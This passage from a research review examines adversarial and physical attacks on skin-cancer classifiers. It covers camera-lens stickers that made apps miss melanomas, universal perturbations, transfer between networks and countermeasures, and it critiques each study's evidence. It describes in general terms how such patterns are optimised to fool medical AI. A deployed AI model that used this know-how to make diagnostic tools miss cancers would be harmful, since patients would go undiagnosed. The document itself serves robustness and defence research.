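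Hekler and colleagues call the method inexpensive because it needs no new equipment, but they say that asking doctors to take several photographs of every lesion is time-consuming and impractical. Taking extra photographs only when the first score is near the threshold would save time and catch many of the unstable cases. It would miss lesions that score far above the threshold in one photograph and far below it in the next, or the reverse.

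## Can a sticker on the camera lens mislead skin cancer apps?

In a laboratory test, transparent stickers with faint coloured spots made three skin cancer apps miss more melanomas, but it is unclear how much of this was due to the pattern of the spots. Oda and Takemoto (2025), in *Mobile applications for skin cancer detection are vulnerable to physical camera-based adversarial attacks*, put the stickers over the cameras of two tablets and photographed lesions on a monitor. One sticker raised the share of melanomas that the app DermoApp got wrong from 33% to 83%, while its errors on nevi barely changed. Surgical ink, by contrast, made Moleanalyzer pro raise more false alarms on nevi.

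Unlike the dots and lines in PADv1, these spots were optimised to fool neural networks. They then had to work through a real camera on apps whose internals the researchers could not see.

### How a spot on the lens tints the picture

When a camera is focused on a mole, light from each point on the skin passes through the full width of the lens and meets at one point on the sensor. A small spot on the lens blocks or colours only part of that light, so the mole stays sharp and the spot appears as a pale, blurred patch of colour.

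Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019), in *Adversarial camera stickers*, introduced this type of attack and described the patch as a blend of two colours:

$$x' = (1-\alpha)\,x + \alpha\,\gamma$$

Here $x$ is the original value of a pixel, $\gamma$ is the colour of the spot, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the tint, which fades to zero away from the centre of the spot. In an invented example, a 10% blend of pure blue changes a skin pixel from (200, 150, 130) to (180, 135, 143). The tint resembles the colour casts that Petrie and colleagues simulated, but covers only part of the picture.

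A sticker on the lens can't add fine detail to a photograph, but it can add a broad tint. When an app shrinks the photograph to the network's input size, fine patterns tend to average out, while a broad tint stays almost unchanged.

### Why one pattern can affect many lesions

The sticker adds the same patches to every photograph, so the attacker needs a single pattern $p$ that does harm on average over many lesions:

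$$\max_p \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(c(x_i, p)),\, y_i\big)$$

The function $\ell$ measures how wrong the network's answer is for image $x_i$ with correct diagnosis $y_i$, and $c(x_i, p)$ is that image with the patches added. Researchers call such a pattern a universal perturbation. Takemoto's group had earlier studied purely digital ones in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto).

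A universal pattern can work if its tint adds roughly the same amount of evidence for a wrong diagnosis to every picture. For example, if the tint lowers the log-odds of melanoma by 2, melanomas that scored 0.60 or 0.85 on clean images drop below the 0.50 threshold, while one that scored 0.95 stays above it.

In the simulations by Oda and Takemoto, the wrong diagnosis was usually "vascular lesion". With a pattern designed on the ResNet-18 network, VGG-16 classified 75% to 87% of the images in each of the other classes as vascular lesions. The researchers did not design the pattern to produce a particular wrong diagnosis, and they attribute the result to the mix of classes. Only 43 of their 3,015 test images show vascular lesions, so a network that always predicted that class would be wrong 99% of the time, compared with 33% for one that always predicted "nevus".

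### From known networks to unknown ones

Oda and Takemoto couldn't see the apps' inner workings, so they trained 11 surrogate models on the ISIC 2018 images, which were 84.0% to 90.2% accurate on clean images. They designed a pattern of spots on each surrogate and tested it on the other ten, using software to add the spots to stored images.

The patterns from ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B1 transferred best. Each made eight of the ten other networks misclassify more than 80% of the images. ViT-Small-16, a small vision transformer, was the most resistant, misclassifying at most 48% of the images with any pattern.

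In simulation, random spots produced error rates of 15.3% to 25.4%. Oda and Takemoto treat this as roughly the normal error rate, though it is 2 to 11 percentage points above each network's error on clean images. The most effective designed patterns raised error far more.

The patterns probably transfer because networks trained on the same images learn similar cues. A broad tint can disturb colour cues that many networks share, whereas a fine pixel pattern may depend on one network's exact weights. The developers may also have trained their apps on the public ISIC images, which would make the surrogates more similar to these apps than to a product trained on private hospital images.

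In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) report that digital attacks on dermoscopic images transferred between convolutional networks with an average success rate of 95.4%. But the networks were trained on everyday photographs and never retrained to recognise skin lesions. Such networks would get most diagnoses wrong even without an attack, so the 95.4% is weak evidence that attacks transfer between working skin classifiers.

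### Results on the three apps

Oda and Takemoto searched the app stores in September 2024 and chose three apps advertised as using neural networks. DermoApp labels lesions only as "melanoma" or "not melanoma". SkiniveMD, whose maker aims it at health professionals, covers more than 50 skin conditions and requires dermoscopic images to assess cancer risk. Blemish Types sorts lesions into several diagnoses.

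The researchers made a sticker from each surrogate's pattern. The table shows the results for the ResNet-18 sticker, whose pattern had transferred best in simulation.

| App | Melanoma errors, without → with sticker | Nevus errors, without → with sticker | Overall accuracy, without → with sticker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DermoApp | 33% → 83% of 100 | 8% → 6% of 50 | 75% → 43% |
| SkiniveMD | 60% → 85% of 20 | 25% → 25% of 20 | 57.5% → 45% |
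| Blemish Types | 15% → 60% of 20 | 15% → 10% of 20 | 85% → 65% |

The attack success rate on melanomas was highest for SkiniveMD, at 85%, but that app already got 60% of them wrong without a sticker. The sticker raised the error rate on melanomas most for DermoApp, by 50 percentage points. DermoApp's overall accuracy also fell the most, by 33 percentage points (a 43% relative drop), partly because two thirds of its test images were melanomas.

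Whenever DermoApp misclassifies a melanoma, it misses the cancer. The other two apps could also mistake a melanoma for a different cancer, which might still prompt the user to see a doctor.

Oda and Takemoto also calculated success rates using only the melanomas that each app had classified correctly without a sticker. Some of these rates have wide 95% confidence intervals because they are based on little data.

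| App | Correct melanomas that became wrong | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DermoApp | 51 of 67 | 76% | 65% to 85% |
| SkiniveMD | 7 of 8 | 88% | 53% to 98% |
| Blemish Types | 9 of 17 | 53% | 31% to 74% |

This way of counting excludes the baseline errors, but it also leaves out errors that the sticker corrected. SkiniveMD got 12 melanomas wrong without the sticker and 17 with it. Since 7 correct answers became wrong, 2 wrong ones must have become correct. A standard paired test on these changes gives a p-value of 0.18, so the rise in errors from 60% to 85% could be chance. The same test gives 0.004 for Blemish Types, which had 9 changes in one direction and none in the other. DermoApp had 51 and 1, so chance is not a plausible explanation for its result.

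SkiniveMD's error rate on nevi stayed at 25% only because four of its 15 correct answers became wrong while four of its five wrong answers became correct. Oda and Takemoto describe the app's predictions as unstable, and some of these answers might have changed in a second round of photographs even without a sticker. The same applies to the 7 of 8 melanomas, because the images were chosen after an app had classified them correctly once, so any later change counts as damage.

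### Was it the pattern or the film?

Oda and Takemoto report no results from the real apps for a blank sticker or one with random spots. Whatever its pattern, a film over the lens might soften the picture, add haze or change the camera's automatic focus and exposure. The simulations with random spots can't show whether this happens, because the software added only patches of colour.

The other ten stickers offer some indirect evidence. If the designed patterns caused the errors, those that transferred well in simulation should have caused more errors in the apps. The second column of the next table gives each pattern's average error rate on the ten other networks, calculated from the published transfer results. For random spots and clean images, the average covers all 11 networks.

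| Source of the pattern | Average error in simulation | Melanoma errors, DermoApp | Melanoma errors, SkiniveMD | Melanoma errors, Blemish Types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84% | 83% | 85% | 60% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 83% | 77% | 80% | 70% |
| MobileNetV2 | 74% | 81% | 75% | 50% |
| VGG-16 | 73% | 85% | 80% | 50% |
| DenseNet-201 | 69% | 77% | 80% | 65% |
| VGG-19 | 69% | 76% | 80% | 65% |
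| ResNet-50 | 67% | 79% | 80% | 50% |
| DenseNet-121 | 63% | 70% | 80% | 65% |
| ViT-Small-16 | 62% | 83% | 60% | 65% |
| MobileNetV3 | 45% | 73% | 70% | 60% |
| ViT-Base-16 | 44% | 86% | 60% | 60% |
| Random spots | 19% | no result | no result | no result |
| No spots | 13% | 33% | 60% | 15% |

A pattern's success in simulation did not predict its success on DermoApp or Blemish Types (correlations of 0.10 and 0.01, respectively). ViT-Base-16's pattern was the weakest in simulation but caused the most melanoma errors on DermoApp. MobileNetV3's pattern was almost as weak in simulation but did as much damage on Blemish Types as ResNet-18's. These results would be expected if most of the harm came from having a sticker on the lens, whatever its pattern, although the patterns might also have affected the apps in ways that did not show up in the surrogates.

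SkiniveMD fits the intended explanation better, with a correlation of 0.73. The two patterns from vision transformers left its melanoma error rate at 60%, the same as with no sticker. If the film alone caused the extra errors, those two stickers should have raised the rate too. Skinive's *Ultimate Technical, Scientific & API Specification* describes the system as convolutional, which may be why patterns designed on convolutional networks caused more errors. But the difference between 60% and 85% is only five melanomas.

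The types of error give another clue to how the stickers worked. In simulation, ResNet-18's pattern made VGG-16 misclassify 86% of nevi, mostly as vascular lesions. DermoApp could not show such a shift, because "not melanoma" is correct for any nevus and wrong for any melanoma. Blemish Types could have shown it, but its nevus errors fell from 15% to 10%. Oda and Takemoto note that stickers sometimes corrected mistakes by changing the answer to "nevus". Both observations suggest that the stickers hid signs of melanoma, but ordinary loss of image quality could do the same.

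Li and colleagues dealt with this problem by choosing the wrong answer in advance. They designed stickers to make a known network, ResNet-50, mistake one everyday object for another, such as a keyboard for a computer mouse. They filmed each object through a sticker from many angles. Across five videos of 1,000 frames each, the network gave the chosen wrong answer in about 52% of frames and the correct one in 27%. A dirty or hazy lens would be unlikely to produce one particular wrong answer so often.

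Because the apps use different sets of diagnoses, Oda and Takemoto did not choose a specific wrong diagnosis for the attack to produce, so they lost this safeguard. They report that several types of film gave similar success rates in preliminary tests, and infer that the pattern matters more than the film. But the rates would also be similar if the films themselves all did the same harm.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that these stickers made DermoApp and Blemish Types miss more melanomas, but much weaker evidence that the optimised patterns were responsible. If a blank film caused the same errors, the finding would be less important as evidence of a deliberate attack and more important as evidence of an accidental risk, because many people put protective films over their phone cameras.

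### Three tries and a monitor

Oda and Takemoto tested each image up to three times. For DermoApp and Blemish Types, they counted an image as an error if any answer was wrong. For SkiniveMD, they used the most frequent answer.

The single-error rule can inflate the difference that a sticker makes, because each extra try gives the app another chance to make an error, just as repeat photographs of a mole do. If every image got three independent tries, DermoApp's melanoma error rates of 33% without the sticker and 83% with it would correspond to 12.5% and 45% for a single photograph, an increase of about 32 percentage points instead of 50. For Blemish Types, 15% and 60% would correspond to 5% and 26%, an increase of 21 points instead of 45. If an app always gave the same answer to the same image, the rule would not affect the error rates. The true single-photograph rates probably lie between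 these two cases, provided that images got as many tries without the sticker as with it.

The rule does not explain why melanomas were affected more than nevi, since one wrong answer in three was enough to count as an error for nevi too.

The researchers photographed a monitor to avoid involving patients. They used the same screen, distance and lighting with and without the stickers, so the screen alone can't explain the extra errors, but it could affect how many there were. A photograph of a screen loses detail and can pick up the screen's pixel grid, which may leave melanoma scores closer to the threshold and easier for a sticker to push across it. DermoApp was right on 75% of the clean images, far below the 96.8% its developer reports.

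Other parts of the set-up may have made the attack easier or harder than in practice. A fixed mount held the camera steady, whereas a person photographing their own back would vary the distance and angle. The experiment also did not include a dermatoscope, which would add its own lenses and light in front of the sticker when clipped over the camera. The results show that stickers can affect working apps through a real camera, but the percentages may not apply to photographs of skin.

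### Developers and later studies

None of the three developers appears to have responded publicly, and the news report by Flinn (2025), *Skin Cancer Detection Apps Shown Vulnerable to Camera Sticker Hacks, Study Finds*, contains no comment from them. Flinn gives success rates of 50% to 80% without the baselines, which makes the effect on SkiniveMD look much larger than it was. Flinn also writes that the attack requires no technical skill, which is true of attaching a finished sticker, but designing the pattern involved training neural networks.

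The apps come with warnings not to rely on them for a diagnosis. Skinive (2025) calls its app "NOT a diagnostic tool" in the manual for a version issued two months before the sticker study came out. Blemish Types has a similar warning in its store description, according to AppGoblin's *Blemish Types, Skin Cancer ID*, which also lists an update in May 2026. No public evidence shows whether that update changed how the app responds to stickers.

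No one appears to have replicated the experiment or published a later lens-based test on a medical app. The attacks that Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska tested in 2025 did not involve a camera. *AI in Dermato-Oncology* describes another digital test, in which researchers added one misleading word, "benign" or "malign", to a corner of each of 52 dermoscopic images before giving them to vision–language models. A word written on the lens would be too blurred to read.

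Research on other kinds of camera has continued. Wei and colleagues describe an attack that puts a coloured film in front of the lens, and *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (2023) includes stickers with patterns that look like raindrops. He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, studied small scratches on the lenses of driving cameras. On a public set of driving images, simulated scratches changed networks' estimates of the distance to vehicles, making them up to 32% shorter or 36% longer. Such scratches need a bright, compact light source to produce a streak, so it is unclear whether they would have any effect under the more even light of a dermatoscope.

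He and colleagues argue that a routine inspection would expose a sticker, because it has no innocent reason to be on the lens and marks every picture. Oda and Takemoto argue that theirs would pass for a protective film. Each view is plausible for the type of camera involved, because an unfamiliar sheet would look odd on a car's camera but a clear film would not look odd on a phone. The sticker's faint colour shifts would probably be hard to notice in a single photograph, but the same tint in the same place in photographs of several moles would be a warning sign.

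Three apps are also a small share of the market. Dermatology Times' *EADV Review Reveals Gaps in Safety, Privacy, and Validation for Dermatology Apps* reports that a 2026 update to a European review identified 38 AI tools for detecting skin cancer. SkiniveMD is in Class I, the lowest risk class for medical devices in the EU. The sticker study did not include SkinVision, which reached Class IIa in August 2025 according to SkinVision (2025). It also left out DERM, an autonomous system that received a Class III mark in February 2025, according to Skin Analytics' *Regulatory Certification* page. The certificates do not show whether a sticker would mislead either product.

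## Do some network architectures lose less accuracy than others?

Some architectures lose much less accuracy than others within a single experiment, but none has consistently lost the least across different disturbances. Simulated lens spots sharply reduced the accuracy of one vision transformer but had little effect on a smaller one. Inception-v3 lost less accuracy than Wide ResNet under blur but more in dim light. Only one experiment, PADv1, compared several architectures on real marks, so most of the evidence comes from disturbances simulated in software.

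### Physical and simulated disturbances

The table covers dermoscopy experiments on networks of known architecture. The drawn marks come from PADv1, the surgical ink from the Heidelberg images, and the blur and dimming from Petrie and colleagues. The lens spots are simulated and come from Oda and Takemoto. For these, the disturbed figure is each network's average accuracy under patterns designed on the other ten networks.

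| Architecture | Disturbance | Clean | Disturbed | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of five convolutional networks | Drawn marks (physical) | 82% | 57% | Accuracy |
| MobileNet | Drawn marks (physical) | 90.6% | at most about 57% | Accuracy |
| Inception-v4 (Moleanalyzer pro) | Surgical ink (physical) | 84.1% | 45.8% | Specificity |
| EfficientNet-B3, trained on skewed data | Surgical ink (part physical, part digital) | 0.990 | 0.902 | AUROC |
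| Wide ResNet | Strong blur (simulated) | 0.92 | 0.62 | AUROC |
| Inception-v3 | Strong blur (simulated) | 0.91 | 0.72 | AUROC |
| Wide ResNet | 40% dimmer (simulated) | 0.92 | 0.84 | AUROC |
| Inception-v3 | 40% dimmer (simulated) | 0.91 | 0.79 | AUROC |
| Average of nine convolutional networks | Lens spots (simulated) | 86% | 30% | Accuracy |
| MobileNetV3 | Lens spots (simulated) | 86% | 37% | Accuracy |
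| ViT-Base-16 | Lens spots (simulated) | 90% | 30% | Accuracy |
| ViT-Small-16 | Lens spots (simulated) | 90% | 67% | Accuracy |

Only rows from the same experiment are comparable. For example, Moleanalyzer pro and EfficientNet-B3 were both tested on the Heidelberg ink, but they were trained on different images.

The results for MobileNet conflict. The PADv1 manuscript says drawn marks affect it little, although the manuscript's figures suggest a large loss of accuracy. With lens spots, MobileNetV3 lost the least accuracy of the nine convolutional networks, while the older MobileNetV2 lost 54 points, close to the average of 56. The versions differ enough in design that a result for one may not apply to another.

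Robustness also varies too much among vision transformers to be predicted from the architecture type alone. ViT-Small lost 23 points and ViT-Base lost 61, although the two differ mainly in size. Oda and Takemoto apparently trained only one network of each kind, so part of the gap could come from chance variation between training runs.

No architecture has proved immune. *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* found every architecture it tested brittle to both artificial changes and repeat photographs. Every architecture tested on SAM-C was also brittle.

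### Resisting a pattern and supplying one

The next table shows separately how vulnerable five of the networks in the lens simulation are and how useful each one is to an attacker as a surrogate model.

| Network | Accuracy lost to random spots | Error with other networks' patterns | Error with its own pattern | Error its pattern caused in other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 2 points | 67% | 91% | 73% |
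| ResNet-18 | 10 points | 74% | 95% | 84% |
| MobileNetV3 | 6 points | 63% | 50% | 45% |
| ViT-Small-16 | 8 points | 33% | 31% | 62% |
| ViT-Base-16 | 6 points | 70% | 91% | 44% |

ViT-Base was about as easy to fool as a typical convolutional network, but the pattern designed to attack it had little effect on the other networks. ViT-Small was hard to fool, but its pattern worked better on other networks than ViT-Base's did.

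Testing a network only with the pattern designed on it can underestimate its vulnerability. MobileNetV3 misclassified 50% of images with its own pattern, but 89% with the one designed on EfficientNet-B1. A perfect search on MobileNetV3 would have found a pattern at least that harmful, so the search used must have missed the most harmful pattern. Similarly, ViT-Small misclassified 31% of images with its own pattern and 48% with one designed on another network. A better search might find patterns that cause even more errors.

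The networks rank differently under random spots. VGG-16 and VGG-19 lost about 2 points each, the least of all 11 networks, while ViT-Small lost more than eight of the other networks did. An accidental smear on a lens probably resembles random spots more than an optimised pattern, so the network that best withstands an attacker may not be the best choice for guarding against careless use.

### Universal perturbations in 2021

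VGG networks also did best against random noise in an earlier digital comparison. In 2021, Hirano and colleagues tested seven architectures on the ISIC 2018 images. For each network, they used the training images to build an almost invisible universal perturbation and added it to every test image. They also made patterns, about half as strong, that pushed images towards a chosen diagnosis.

| Architecture | Flip rate, universal pattern | Flip rate, random noise of equal size | Called melanoma, targeted pattern | Called melanoma, random noise |
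|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 92.2% | 14.1% | 94.4% | 12.2% |
| VGG-16 | 87.6% | 4.9% | 40.4% | 8.3% |
| VGG-19 | 89.2% | 5.2% | 64.6% | 8.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.9% | 11.6% | 92.4% | 11.8% |
| InceptionResNetV2 | 94.5% | 16.7% | 97.3% | 16.1% |
| DenseNet-121 | 93.8% | 12.0% | 90.5% | 13.4% |
| DenseNet-169 | 93.8% | 11.7% | 92.9% | 12.2% |

The untargeted flip rates are all so high that the networks' ranking hardly matters, and the ranking changes with the type of limit placed on the pattern. These figures are for patterns limited in total size. When the researchers limited the change to each pixel instead, DenseNet-121 went from nearly the most affected network to the least affected, with a flip rate of 82.9%.

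VGG-16 appears much more robust than the other six networks to patterns that push images towards "melanoma", which would cause false alarms. This advantage nearly disappears with patterns that push images towards "nevus", which are more dangerous because they could hide a melanoma. Those patterns made VGG-16 call 89.6% of images nevi, compared with 92% to 98% for the other networks.

These are white-box results. On skin images, the pattern generated from Inception-v3 changed about 45% of predictions on average in the other architectures, half the rate in Inception-v3 itself. Targeted patterns generated from Inception-v3 had almost no effect on the other architectures.

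### ConvNeXt, MobileNet and EfficientNet under AutoAttack

ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that borrows ideas from transformers, had by far the best result in a December 2025 benchmark. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (Neethunath, Gladston Raj and Pradeepan, 2025) compared five architectures on 3,297 dermoscopic images labelled benign or malignant, including 660 for testing.

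Most of the attacks use the network's gradient, which shows for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would push the answer towards an error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all pixels once in the harmful direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and keeps the total change within a set limit. AutoAttack is a standard suite of four attacks, including one that needs no gradients and tries square patches at random positions. The benchmark's settings list only two of these four attacks, so the full suite might lower the scores further.

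Neethunath and colleagues trained each network twice, once normally and once with adversarial training, which teaches the network the correct answers for images altered to fool it. The table gives the networks' accuracy.

| Architecture | Normal training, clean | Normal training, AutoAttack | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, FGSM | Adversarial training, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
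| ResNet-50 | 88.9% | 0.0% | 60.2% | 82.7% | 27.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 89.6% | 0.3% | 70.2% | 85.6% | 47.0% |
| MobileNetV2 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 70.2% | 66.4% | 0.2% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 88.0% | 0.0% | 46.5% | 80.8% | 7.4% |
| ConvNeXt | 87.7% | 12.7% | 82.3% | 81.2% | 73.8% |

About 55% of the images are benign, so a program that always answered "benign" would score about 55% under any attack. Only the adversarially trained ConvNeXt scored higher. Its lead is far too large to be due to the choice of test images, but each result comes from a single training run.

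After adversarial training, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B2 were all more accurate on images altered by FGSM than on clean ones, by 34 points in EfficientNet-B2's case. This is odd because an attack should not improve accuracy. On clean images, the AUROC of ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B2 fell to 0.45 and 0.39, which is worse than guessing. Neethunath and colleagues do not explain either result.

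One possible cause is batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values using averages from its training images. If those averages came mostly from attacked images, they could be wrong for clean ones. ConvNeXt is the only one of the five that does not normally use batch normalisation, so its lead could partly reflect a training problem in the other four.

Neethunath and colleagues suggest that MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B2 are fragile because they rely on depthwise convolutions, which filter each channel separately to save computation. But ConvNeXt uses them too, so they can't explain the difference alone. The networks also differ in size, filter width and pre-training, and the benchmark doesn't separate the effects of these factors.

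*Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) compares ResNet-50 with and without attention, a mechanism that gives some parts of the image more weight. The plain network was slightly more accurate on clean skin images (90.5% against 88%), but it lost more accuracy under PGD attacks. Even the faintest attack reduced its accuracy by 24%.

### Noise without gradients

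Moniak and Jaworek-Korjakowska attacked ResNet-50 and three sizes of EfficientNet (B0, B4 and B7) without using information from inside the networks. They added noise to skin images in three ways: uniformly at random, through a soft-edged mask, and within anatomical regions outlined by a segmentation model (software that traces objects in a picture).

Accuracy fell by up to 23.75%, and the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive predictions that are correct, fell by up to 50%. F1 can fall much further than accuracy when a network starts missing a rare class. Both figures are maximums, so they don't show the typical loss or which network did best, and the 23.75% can't be compared with the average loss in PADv1. The images came from the ISIC 2018 set and from crops of whole-body scans, which are not dermoscopic.

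Noise not tuned to a particular network is more like an image corruption than an optimised attack. This makes the experiment more relevant to poor-quality photographs than AutoAttack is, although software added the noise after the photographs were taken.

### Why a digital ranking may not hold for ink or light

A pixel attack looks for the direction in which a network is weakest, whereas ink or dim light changes the picture in a direction set by physics. For small changes $\delta_i$ to the pixels, a network's score changes by approximately

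$$\Delta s \approx \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad \text{and by at most } \epsilon \sum_i |g_i| \text{ if } |\delta_i| \leq \epsilon,$$

where $g_i$ is the effect of pixel $i$ on the score. Take two networks that look at four pixels. Network A has effects of 3, −3, 3 and −3, and network B has an effect of 1 for every pixel. An attacker who can change each pixel by one unit moves A's score by 12 and B's by 4. If a brighter lamp raises every pixel by one unit, A's score doesn't move at all, while B's still changes by 4. Network A is three times as vulnerable to the attack but immune to the lamp.

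Real disturbances are often too large for this approximation to hold, which is another reason to test them directly. No one appears to have compared ConvNeXt with other architectures on marked skin.

### What the surrogate and the target share

Similar training can matter as much as similar architecture for whether an attack transfers between models. Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial attack vulnerability of medical image analysis systems*, tested this with Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 on eye photographs, chest X-rays and microscope images of lymph nodes, but not on dermoscopy images.

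Developers often start with a network pre-trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, instead of random weights. On eye photographs, pre-trained networks had an AUROC of 0.94 without an attack. Attacks designed on a pre-trained surrogate reduced this to 0.00 when the surrogate and target had the same architecture and to 0.24 when their architectures differed. Attacks designed on a surrogate trained from random weights left the AUROC at 0.80 and 0.86. All the targets were pre-trained, so the larger drops came from the surrogate sharing that starting point.

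Bortsova and colleagues think that pre-trained networks keep some of what they learned from ImageNet, which brings their decision boundaries closer together, so a change that carries an image across one network's boundary is more likely to carry it across another's. The effect was in the same direction but smaller for chest X-rays. But on lymph node images, pre-training did not improve accuracy, and attacks transferred less well between pre-trained networks than between randomly initialized ones, except when the target had a small training set.

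Shared training data had a similar effect. With random starting weights and the same architecture, an attack lowered the AUROC on eye photographs from 0.86 to 0.44 when the surrogate and target networks were trained on the same images. The AUROC fell only to 0.56 when the surrogate was trained on a separate set of equal size, and to 0.75 when that set was half as large.

Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022) showed in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification* that universal perturbations made from everyday photographs can also fool medical networks with this kind of pre-training, so an attacker may not need any medical images.

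All 11 networks in the lens simulation started from pre-trained weights and were trained on the same 7,000 skin images, which probably raised their transfer rates. The size of that effect is unclear because Bortsova and colleagues tested faint pixel noise rather than a broad tint.

### Foundation models and vision–language models

A foundation model is a large network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to particular tasks. In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) used simulated image faults to test two such models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D. Both outline structures in medical images, so the dermoscopy test measured how well they traced a lesion, not whether they diagnosed it correctly.

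The researchers compared full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, with methods that need less computation, such as LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover, so 1 is perfect.

| Model and method | Clean score, dermoscopy | Average drop from general image faults |
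|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, full fine-tuning | 0.953 | 0.020 |
| MedSAM, LoRA | 0.926 | 0.015 |
| SAM-Med2D, full fine-tuning | 0.944 | 0.029 |
| SAM-Med2D, LoRA | 0.921 | 0.106 |

Cui and colleagues conclude that robustness depends mainly on the fine-tuning method and that LoRA is consistently the worst. The results for SAM-Med2D fit that conclusion, since LoRA more than tripled the drop, but in MedSAM LoRA had the smallest drop of any method on dermoscopy images. The method clearly matters, but its effect depends on the model.

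They also asked vision–language models questions about several kinds of medical images. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest accuracy on clean images, 67.0%, but lost 36.1 points when the images had faults. GPT-4o mini started at 50.0% and lost about 6 points, and the medical model MedGemma lost 3.1 points. These results are not specific to dermoscopy, and newer versions have since replaced both general-purpose models.

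*AI in Dermato-Oncology* tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 in April 2026 on dermoscopic images of 26 melanomas and 26 nevi. Their accuracy on unperturbed images was only 58% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing, so they had little accuracy above chance to lose. Gemini recognised every nevus but missed 22 of the 26 melanomas, while Claude's errors were more evenly split, with a sensitivity of 61.5% and a specificity of 65.4%. Text within an image can also influence these models' diagnoses.

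When the researchers asked three times about the same unchanged image, each model gave inconsistent answers for 15% to 25% of the lesions. A conventional classifier normally gives the same score every time it receives the same file. To measure how ink or blur affects a vision–language model, researchers would need to repeat the question for both the clean and the altered image, or they could mistake this variation for an effect of the ink or blur.

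## Which countermeasures recover the lost accuracy?

Photographing a mole before anyone draws on it avoids the errors that ink causes, and cropping out the ink also worked well in Heidelberg. Software remedies have usually recovered less accuracy, and researchers have tested them mainly on simulated faults. For example, one method that repairs damaged images recovered only 12% to 28% of the accuracy lost to simulated corruption on dermoscopic images. No one appears to have tested a countermeasure on the PADv1 dots and lines or on a camera sticker.

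### Before the photograph

Photographing lesions before marking the skin would have prevented the 41 extra false alarms in the Heidelberg ink study with almost no extra effort. The best approach is less clear when the skin is already marked, because wiping off the ink can leave a residue or redden the skin.

*DermAI* (Bezerra, Thyago and colleagues, 2025) describes a smartphone app with rules for photographing lesions. Clinicians avoid marking the lesion beforehand, centre it using guides on the screen and hold the phone about 5 cm away. A similar rule would be to remove any film from the camera lens and clean the glass.

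Such rules protect against accidents but do little against someone who controls the camera and wants a wrong diagnosis, since that person can ignore the rules.

### Automatic quality checks

The same app checks each photograph as soon as it is taken and prompts the user to retake it if the quality is poor. A small network, MobileNetV3, runs four yes-or-no checks for sharpness, blur, exposure and compression damage. Bezerra and colleagues trained it partly on pictures with simulated faults. The network runs on the phone, so the main drawback is the time spent on retakes.

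The team does not report how often the check rejected a photograph or whether retaking it improved the diagnosis. They also used the check to remove poor images from PAD-UFES-20, a public training collection of ordinary smartphone photographs rather than dermoscopic ones. Average accuracy rose from 74.6% to 78.2% on test images from that collection and from 49.8% to 52.0% on photographs from the team's own hospital in Brazil. On a third collection, it fell slightly, from 16.7% to 15.8%. Training on the hospital's own photographs helped far more than removing poor images, raising accuracy there to 80.4%.

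Hernández Montilla, Medela and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Dermatology Image Quality Assessment via Cross-Domain Training*, built a check that scores image quality from 1 to 10. They made 1,800 degraded versions of 100 good pictures, mostly of skin, with faults such as blur, compression and altered brightness or colour. Forty people without medical training rated every picture, and the team trained networks to predict the average rating. Because rated skin images are scarce, they added thousands of everyday photographs to the training set, which gave the best results across both kinds of picture.

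The ratings measure how good a picture looks, not whether a classifier will diagnose it correctly. Hernández Montilla and colleagues reasonably argue that anyone can see blur or overexposure, but a photograph of a mole with ink beside it can be sharp and well exposed. A lens sticker also leaves the mole sharp and adds only a pale tint, which a viewer who has never seen the mole may take for its real colour. A check based only on the finished photograph has the same difficulty, because a bluish picture of pink skin can look like an accurate picture of bluish skin.

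### Correcting a colour cast

Colour constancy is the ability to see an object as the same colour under different lamps. Software imitates it by estimating the colour of the light and dividing it out. Take the patch of skin from the earlier example, with true values of (200, 150, 130), which a camera with gains of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.2 records as (180, 150, 156). A grey card with true values of (180, 180, 180) would come out as (162, 180, 216) in the same picture. Comparing the two sets of card values reveals the gains, and dividing by them restores the skin:

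$$\left(\frac{180}{0.9},\; \frac{150}{1.0},\; \frac{156}{1.2}\right) = (200,\; 150,\; 130)$$

Without a card, the software has to estimate the colour of the light from the picture. The simplest method, "grey world", assumes that the scene is grey on average and scales the three colour channels until their averages match. Skin is not grey, so the corrected colours are wrong, but the error is nearly the same under both lamps. The table shows this for one point in a lesion, assuming that the whole picture has the same average colour as the skin patch.

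| Light | Average of the picture | Lesion as recorded | Lesion after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | (200, 150, 130) | (120, 80, 60) | (96, 85, 74) |
| Bluish | (180, 150, 156) | (108, 80, 72) | (97, 86, 75) |

The two recorded versions of the lesion differ by 12 in both red and blue, and the corrected versions differ by 1. A network would therefore receive almost the same lesion colours under either lamp. The correction is trivial to compute, but the developer has to apply it to the training images too, or the corrected photographs will differ from the images the network was trained on.

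In the simulations by Petrie and colleagues, a strong blue cast lowered Wide ResNet's AUROC from 0.92 to 0.81, so correcting the cast could recover at most 0.11. A real correction would often recover less, because the camera cannot store values above 255. If the cast multiplies a blue value of 230 by 1.2, the camera stores 255, and dividing by 1.2 gives about 213 instead of 230.

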